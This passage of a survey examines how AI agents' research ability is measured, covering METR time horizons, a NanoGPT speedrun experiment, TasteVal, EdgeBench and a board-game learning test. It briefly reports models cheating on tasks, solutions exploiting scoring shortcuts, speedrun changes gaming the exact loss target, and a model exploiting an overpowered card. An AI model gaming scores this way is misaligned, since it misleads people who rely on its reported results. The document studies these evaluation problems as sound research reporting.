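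METR thinks the instructions and exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. What counts as cheating can also be unclear. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost credit for aiming at a score threshold that the task had given them. A newer model may be better than its predecessor both at the tasks and at finding faults in the tests, so a developer could report a large gain that disappears when someone reads the transcripts.

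### Too few long tasks

Only tasks near an agent's time horizon help much in estimating it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. More than a third of the 228 tasks therefore add almost nothing to the estimate for a model of that strength.

The problem predates Time Horizon 1.1. *How to game the METR plot* notes that frontier models had time horizons of one to four hours in 2025, a range in which the original set had just 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on the six tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The curve fitted to these results gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, but one or two more successes could have changed that estimate substantially.

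The same article suggests that the exponential trend may follow almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. In reply, a METR employee fitted a different kind of curve and also found exponential growth. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and got a similar trend, with wider uncertainty intervals. The choice of a logistic curve therefore probably doesn't explain the exponential trend.

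The METR employee's explanation is that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and that models' raw scores on them rise at a steady rate. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it also shows how much the apparent size of a gain depends on the units. One reader calculated that o3 scored 66% on the tasks and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, a gain of nine points. In METR's original estimates, Opus 4.5's horizon was three times as long as o3's. Human time is a more meaningful unit than benchmark points, but a horizon three times as long doesn't mean the newer model is three times as capable.

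METR acknowledges that it has too few long tasks. Its employees say such tasks are hard to make because someone has to design each one and then pay experts to spend days on it. Collecting the human times METR already has took several researcher-years. With Epoch AI, METR built a set called MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. METR is also working on other measures of ability, many of which wouldn't be expressed in human hours. One employee therefore thought it plausible that METR won't be able to tell whether the models of 2027 have horizons above 200 hours.

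METR argues that models can still be compared despite the wide intervals, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model in a similar way. If the long tasks are unusually hard, all the horizons will be too short, but the order of the models will hardly change. METR still advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous record.

### Errors in the human times

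METR calculated its published intervals as if each task's human time were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times included, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

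Leaving out failed human attempts is another source of error. If a person gives up after six hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, but METR excludes the attempt because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. Other choices make the measured horizons longer. For example, METR's experts are new to each project, and an engineer who already knows the code would need less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do everything such an engineer does in eight hours.

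The growth rate is much more reliable. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. For example, in January 2026, before a small correction, Time Horizon 1.1 put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a difference of 6.5 doublings. If the times for long tasks were twice as long as they should be and those for short tasks were right, the true number of doublings would be 5.5, and the doubling time would be 18% longer.

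METR can't rule out an error of this kind. It has relied on estimates for most of the long tasks, and one of its researchers has pointed out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger experts, whose shorter times would make those tasks look easier than they are. The public data don't show whether this happened.

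The time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

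This could explain some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024, when frontier models were in the easy stretch, but it can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within a year, a doubling about every 97 days. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, would mean a doubling about every five months.

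### Tasks close to what companies train on

The topics of most METR tasks are public, and many are in areas that developers train for, such as machine learning engineering. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its score by buying training data on those topics, possibly without intending to. Models would then improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work.

METR largely concedes the point in its reply. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training. To avoid overstating models' real ability, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is difficult. The choice of tasks may also bias the results, because benchmark designers tend to pick problems that they expect models to solve within a year or two. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but can't be sure that it succeeds.

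METR applied the method to fields outside software and found similar exponential growth, which suggests that the trend is more general than the length of the horizons. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Even within software, task length doesn't always predict success. OpenAI found that models were no more likely to fail on expensive freelance programming jobs than on cheap ones, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR's author doesn't know why.

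### How far software tasks stand in for research

Some of METR's tasks are close to real research work. The ones from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, resemble short contract jobs, such as finding inputs that fool an image classifier. An agent has to plan, write code, run it and respond to the results over many steps, so a longer time horizon is better evidence about research than a higher exam score. It shows that an agent can carry out a well-defined piece of technical work and recover from some of its mistakes.

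The tasks leave out much of what makes research hard. Each comes with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, and none requires the agent to consult a person. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the November update, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam reports that horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work are dozens of times shorter than estimates based on METR's tasks.

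Even an accurate horizon wouldn't show how much faster research would go, because that also depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour analysis, and the researcher does the analysis whenever the agent fails. If writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour, the average time is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4, or 2.5 hours, and the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. If they take two hours, the average is four hours and the agent saves no time. Checking a program with a full set of tests takes minutes, but checking an unexpected experimental result can mean repeating much of the experiment.

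## Machine learning research scored by running the code

Some machine learning research is easy to check. If an agent proposes a faster way to train a small language model, a program can train the model that way and record the result, so the agent can work for days without a person judging each attempt. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes one of the largest public experiments of this kind, with 153 runs in which 18 frontier models tried to train the same small model in as few steps as possible.

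### The rules of the speedrun

The task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small GPT model as efficiently as possible. The model has 124 million weights, and each training step adjusts them slightly. An agent's score is the number of steps the model needs to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Agents mainly improve the optimiser, the procedure that uses prediction errors to adjust the weights.

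The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry needed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of that gap it closed:

share closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

A recipe that needs 2,945 steps has closed half the gap.

A recipe's loss varies slightly with the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it couldn't change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. For an average of eight runs, that means a margin of 3.09 × σ / √8, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run, so σ must be about 0.0013. An agent that submitted 50 such recipes would still have about a 5% chance of getting at least one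 accepted.

Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access. In a smaller experiment that spring, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. Prime Intellect suspected that the agents in its earlier experiments had relied too much on other people's entries. This time the agents were told only that a better method existed. They could still use any optimiser research in their training data. That data ended at different dates for different models, so a newer model's data may have included techniques that its predecessor's didn't.

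The human record may also have been measured by an easier test. The contest had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than it needed under Prime Intellect's rule. The 2,600-step record was a contest entry that had not yet been accepted. If it would also need 40 more steps under Prime Intellect's rule, every model closed slightly more of the gap than was published.

### How much further newer models got

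The table gives results for four pairs of successive models and for Claude Fable 5, which did best.

| Model | Closed after 24 hours | Closed by best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 7% | 7% | 1.6 days |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
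| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 25% | 2.7 days |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 10% | 0.6 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which each ran for about three days in the same harness at the same effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run was more than five times as long as GPT-5.5's. When the models are compared after one day, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead falls from 28 percentage points to 11, and Kimi K3's lead over K2.7 falls from 39 points to 15.

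Some of the differences could be due to chance. Two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart, or 8 percentage points. After one day, GPT-5.6 Sol was 74 steps ahead of GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 was 105 ahead of K2.7, and Opus 5 was 135 ahead of Opus 4.8. The first-day evidence of a real difference is therefore fairly convincing for Opus and much weaker for GPT.

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. This saved computation, but it means the table shows each model's results on a good run. If results follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 54 steps between runs implies that the best of three is about 40 steps ahead of the average. The practice helped every model, so it probably distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts their individual scores.

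Run length may also explain why Grok 4.6, whose best run lasted just over half a day, did worse than Grok 4.5. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, at 28%, was ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol after one day, but its run was about half as long and it finished slightly behind.

The choice of harness may also have affected the results. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap in Prime Intellect's own harness and 46% in the one made for Kimi models, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

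GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 score within 1.5 points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but they closed 36%, 54% and 82% of the gap, respectively. Part of Fable 5's lead comes from running for almost nine days. After one day, it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5.

### How the best models ran their experiments

Almost all the models found the same effective ideas, such as limiting the size of each weight update, keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the weights near the end of training. According to Prime Intellect, the stronger models did better because they tested these ideas more carefully.

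Random variation makes small improvements easy to miss. Suppose a change lowers the true loss by 0.001, and the standard deviation is 0.0013 per run. The improved version would score worse than the original about 29% of the time if an agent ran each once, and about 6% of the time if it averaged eight runs of each. Eight runs take eight times as much compute, so an agent has to decide which ideas to test that thoroughly.

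Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one run and discarded gains too small to set a record alone. They also treated crashes in their own code as evidence that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalisation, a useful technique, because of its own programming errors. Stronger models ran borderline ideas three times and did eight runs only when the result looked promising.

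Some of this was deliberately left out of the rulebook for the agents to discover. The rulebook's estimate of the random variation was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also noticed that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements without using more compute by testing two recipes on the same seed. Benchmark testers gain precision the same way by giving two models the same questions.

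The best models also retested ideas they had rejected, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Strong models also removed parts of their recipes. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new technique made them unnecessary.

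Some agents built small simulations before spending compute on a training run. Kimi K3 used one to tune part of the optimiser until it was almost perfect in theory, but real training went slightly worse, so it dropped the change.

These habits were correlated with better results, but Prime Intellect didn't test whether the habits caused them. It extended the runs that were already going well, which gave those runs more time for retesting. It could test whether the habits help by instructing a weaker model to repeat borderline experiments and revisit old failures.

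### What the same improvement costs a person

Prime Intellect started the agents from a basic recipe, so Fable 5 had plenty of known techniques left to rediscover. METR (2026) started agents from a recipe that people had already improved many times, using the speedrun's main track, which measures training time. METR (2026) had found earlier that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

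METR compared agents with people by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person below that budget and less above it.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each record. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR corrected them and arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,300 has therefore achieved about a 1.3% reduction for that amount.

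Six models each had up to $10,000 and five days to work on the speedrun. The raw results overstated their progress, so METR reran every promising solution at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, so newer models did better here too, but the gains were small. People had spent an estimated 1,650 hours on the speedrun, worth about $250,000.

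The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge into the project, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data and described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some rejected changes worked only because they exploited the exact target, for example by stopping as soon as the loss touched 3.28.

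The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all of which did well in Prime Intellect's experiment. The agents METR did test worked alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot trial on a similar problem, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

METR has since used a version with a limited budget, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to assess new Claude models before release. It gave the task to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and, a few weeks later, to Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR also relied partly on this task in its favourable assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

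### Adapting known methods and inventing new ones

The speedrun rewards any change that works, original or not. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) set agents a task closer to inventing a method. It took five award-winning or highlighted machine learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods the paper had improved on. An agent had up to 24 hours on one chip to beat those older methods.

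An agent based on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's own method on a task about explaining predictions from data that change over time. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks. It gave up on ideas too early, managed its time badly and became overconfident about weak hypotheses. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

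The evidence as of early 2026 is uncertain. With one success in 15, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The runs were also cheap, at $10 to $20 each, but longer runs alone would probably not have helped much, because the GPT-5 agent stopped improving after about nine hours.

By summer, agents were much better at producing working solutions. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours each. The tasks covered developing models, speeding up software, writing code for graphics chips, and solving puzzles. Each came with a working but slow or weak solution to improve. A program scored the result from 0 to 1, using an expert's solution as a reference. Each model attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

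Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged the three attempts, but 0.122 when they counted each model's best attempt. Much of the stronger models' advantage therefore came from being more consistent across attempts. A laboratory that can run an agent several times and check the results would gain less from switching to a stronger model than you would expect from the average scores.

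Li and colleagues also scored separate parts of the work. All the models were good at turning an idea into working code, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97. They differed more in how quickly they found a productive direction (0.47 to 0.61) and in how well they kept their gains and recovered from setbacks (0.77 to 0.93).

Li and colleagues looked for original ideas in each model's best solution to every task, 252 solutions in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into categories, and people reviewed every one it had labelled as a new approach. Only three kept that label. In the largest category, 111 solutions, agents had added several established techniques to a standard approach. Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those.

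The three original solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, while the two best-performing models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, produced none. This is weak evidence that better models are less inventive. If all seven models were equally likely to produce an original solution, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the three came from the top two. The review could also have missed some original solutions, because people checked only the candidates that Opus 4.8 picked out.

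### Isolating the choice of experiments

A high score on any of these tasks could come from good ideas or from good programming. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the two in *TasteVal* by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results but can't write or run experimental code. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which carries out each experiment and reports back. Human experts used the same Coder, which wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model.

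The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and adapting language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them private to prevent leaks. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher could see its scores on one dataset, but its final result came from a hidden one.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

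The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score / model's chip hours to reach the same score

A model's multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took. The score used is the worse of their two final results. If the model takes 20 hours to match the expert's final result after 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. If the expert took 10 hours to reach the model's final result after 40 hours, the multiplier is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged these ratios over six runs per task and then over tasks.

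Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. The comparison is demanding because it sets a model's average run against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 also cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But the 2.3 is partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, then used Opus 5's results against the experts to estimate how Opus 5.5 compares with them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since there were only eight.

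Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder doesn't seem to have held models back. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it worked as a Researcher through the Coder. However, Claude models might give instructions that suit a Claude Coder better than people's instructions do.

The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. It has also risen faster relative to general capability, doubling with every 4.6 points on the ECI since December 2025, compared with 15.7 points before. The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's result and ignoring how long the model took, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The faster growth in the multiplier therefore reflects how much more quickly recent models reach a good result.

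More thinking also seemed to help. Opus 5's multiplier rose as the model used more tokens, and was 1.38 times as high when Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference. When made to keep thinking, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and decided in advance what would make it stop.

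Predicting results is useful because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. Progress has been slow, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap in 2030.

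Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured random variation, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This is surprising because its predecessor, Fable 5, led a speedrun in which careful handling of noise seemed to matter most. The difference may be due to Prime Intellect's rulebook for the speedrun, which discussed noise and required eight runs for every record, and so would have prompted agents to think about it.

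### Efficient experiments without invention

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that 18 models submitted. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published techniques, and some changed the structure of a technique. None contained a part that was new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones, contained no inventions either.

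The human experts invented nothing either, so the lack of invention limits the meaning of the 2.3 multiplier less than it seems to, and it doesn't distinguish the models from the experts on these tasks. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published techniques and 8% modified one. With so few human submissions, the sample could easily have missed an occasional invention.

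The tasks may explain it. METR roughly estimates that an original change in the speedrun takes about eight times as much human effort per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere. Someone with 40 hours of chip time and a known technique still to try has little reason to attempt something new. Opus 5.5's result is therefore good evidence that it chooses efficiently among known options, but weak evidence about what it would do after exhausting them.

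Progress on the speedrun can also come from a single large advance. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from short sequences of tokens. That was a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. Reaching it through successive 1% gains would take about 178 of them, or roughly $440,000 of human work at METR's rate. METR warns that its measure works best when progress is smooth. Both its estimate and TasteVal's could miss most of the value of research that depends on rare large advances.

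TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose all eight. They warn that forecasts based on the multiplier will be too fast if models are improving more slowly at finding problems worth solving.

Real research often lacks a clear score as well. To test the effect, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and gave models only a general description of the goal. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The comparison with people is unfair to the models because the experts had seen their scores. Four tasks are also too few to be sure that either drop is real. But Opus 5 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about nine times as efficient without it, so there is no sign that the newer model's advantage depended on seeing its score.

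## Experiments on whether agents learn during a long task

Research involves running an experiment, learning from the result and choosing a better experiment. A newer model could do better at this because it learns more from each result, or only because its first attempt is stronger. In the speedrun experiments, the best agents retested ideas they had rejected, but Prime Intellect didn't compare them with agents that had to start again without their earlier results, so the experiments can't separate these two explanations. Three projects from 2026 measured learning more directly. In all of them the model's weights stay fixed, so an agent can learn only through its conversation history, notes and files.

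### A smooth average over 134 tasks

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, published *EdgeBench* in July 2026. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. They average 57 hours of expert work each, and an agent has at least 12 hours per task. The agent can test its work locally without limit, or submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or comments.

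ByteDance tested five models and collected about 38,000 hours of interaction. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time elapsed and S(t) is the average best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve has the same S-shape as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but uses the logarithm of time in place of capability.

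Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A curve with a ceiling of 54.3, a t_mid of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 comes within 0.3 points of each of the model's published scores. On that curve, doubling the time from 50 to 100 minutes adds about 10 points, and doubling it from 200 to 400 adds about 5.

The fit accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the averages. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than a point, so the formula is useful for estimating how much a longer run will raise scores across many tasks.

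The formula is much less useful for a single task, where agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. Suppose every task had one obstacle, and the score jumped from zero to its maximum when the agent overcame it. No single task would follow the formula, but the average score across tasks would follow it closely if the jump times formed a rough bell shape on a logarithmic scale. The curve would show how many tasks agents had solved by a given time, but it wouldn't predict when a stuck agent would make progress.

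ByteDance's explanation is that solving some parts of a task helps the agent solve the rest. If x is the share of the available score already earned, progress per unit of logarithmic time is β × x × (1 − x). This rate is highest when half the score has been earned, and it leads to the formula above. The explanation is plausible, but the close fit is weak evidence for it because the example with sudden jumps produces nearly the same curve without any learning. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

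### Learning or more attempts

An agent's best score can rise during a long run even if it isn't learning, because it has more chances to get lucky and larger token budgets raise scores on many tests. ByteDance therefore gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with only the best result kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1.

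This is good evidence that the agent built on its earlier work, but weaker evidence that it learned lessons from that work, because a continuous run also keeps all the files and the agent never has to rewrite its code. ByteDance could separate learning from the reuse of code by restarting an agent every two hours with its notes but without its code.

The feedback helped in one task, where an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, although only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately. When those scores showed that the biggest problem was the speed and separation of the two black holes, the agent focused on that part and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. A scientist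 analysing a new signal would not have this feedback, because it depends on already having the correct answer.

### Learning speed across generations

To compare generations, ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same (6.9 points on average) and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Based on a line fitted to the best two models at each date, the gain doubled about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their best score so far, though newer models didn't always submit more often.

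This suggests that newer models learn faster, but models with similar first scores can still have different knowledge. A model that knows more about a field may have better second and third ideas without learning more from the feedback.

Two hours is also early in a long task. On the full set of tasks, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points after two hours and 9.1 after twelve, so most of its lead came early. Between those times, GPT-5.5 gained 11.6 points and GPT-5.4 gained 9.6, a much smaller difference than a three-month doubling time might suggest. (Problems with GPT-5.4's availability may have lowered its later scores.)

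Memory settings also affect these comparisons. On 42 tasks, when the harness compressed Opus 4.8's history at a million tokens instead of 200,000, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 mostly had the million-token limit, while GPT-5.5 had a limit of 256,000 tokens. This difference could explain all of Opus 4.8's final 2.9-point lead.

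### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published six days before ByteDance's results, reported that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 learned almost nothing. Its test, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player builds a deck and explores a wilderness. Each playthrough has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models played up to 30 times and could take notes, and Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

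The models' scores stayed roughly flat. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher. Both kept making the basic mistake of losing too many cards to fatigue, which ends the day once the deck runs out. They lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks, and Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many as GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.1. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

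Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure, which the company introduced later in July. It runs the same model with ten playthroughs and with only two, takes the better of the last two scores in each case, and subtracts the two-playthrough score from the ten-playthrough score. A strong start raises both scores, so it doesn't count as learning. At the end of July, the differences were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

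GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply in September for another reason. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. The best human player also used it, but Epoch AI banned the card because it made much of the game's strategy unnecessary.

The newest results are more favourable to the models. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, so the title of the July report is out of date. Ou does not include Opus 5.5 among them, perhaps because its large gain came from a single setting. The comparison with people is approximate. In its human trial, Epoch AI measured learning as the difference between a player's first two and last two playthroughs.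 The players knew that the first two wouldn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement.

Learning scores on this test also depend on how well a model manages its notes. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI decided not to make agents tidy their notes because it considers tidying part of the ability it is measuring. Scores also depend on how early the system compresses the history. Earlier compression raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change equals about two and a half to three objectives, as much as most frontier models had gained from practice by October.

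Puzzle games also show signs of progress. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels of games it had to work out for itself. Action counts are a fairly direct measure of how much experience an agent needs. But this comparison covers only the levels that GPT-6 Astra completed, and training on similar games could also have reduced the number of actions it needed.

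### Experience from earlier research tasks

Researchers also need to use what they learned on one project in the next. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using five agents and nine families of machine learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind noisy data. Each agent worked through three to five related tasks in a row, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition it kept its conversation, files and code from earlier tasks, and in the other it started each task afresh. The agents could measure their progress on development data but never saw their scores on the hidden test.

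The main measure is search efficiency:

U = (1 / B) × ∫₀ᴮ (best score found by time t) dt

B is the time limit, so U is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole task. The score counts as zero until the agent has a valid solution. If an agent finds an 80-point solution after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves it, U is 64. If it finds the same solution after 3 minutes, U is eight points higher, at 72, even though the solution is no better.

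The table shows how much each agent gained from keeping its experience.

| Agent | Final score without experience | Gain in search efficiency | Gain in first solution | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

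All five agents searched more efficiently with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with a clearly better solution. A quarter of the way through a task, the agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

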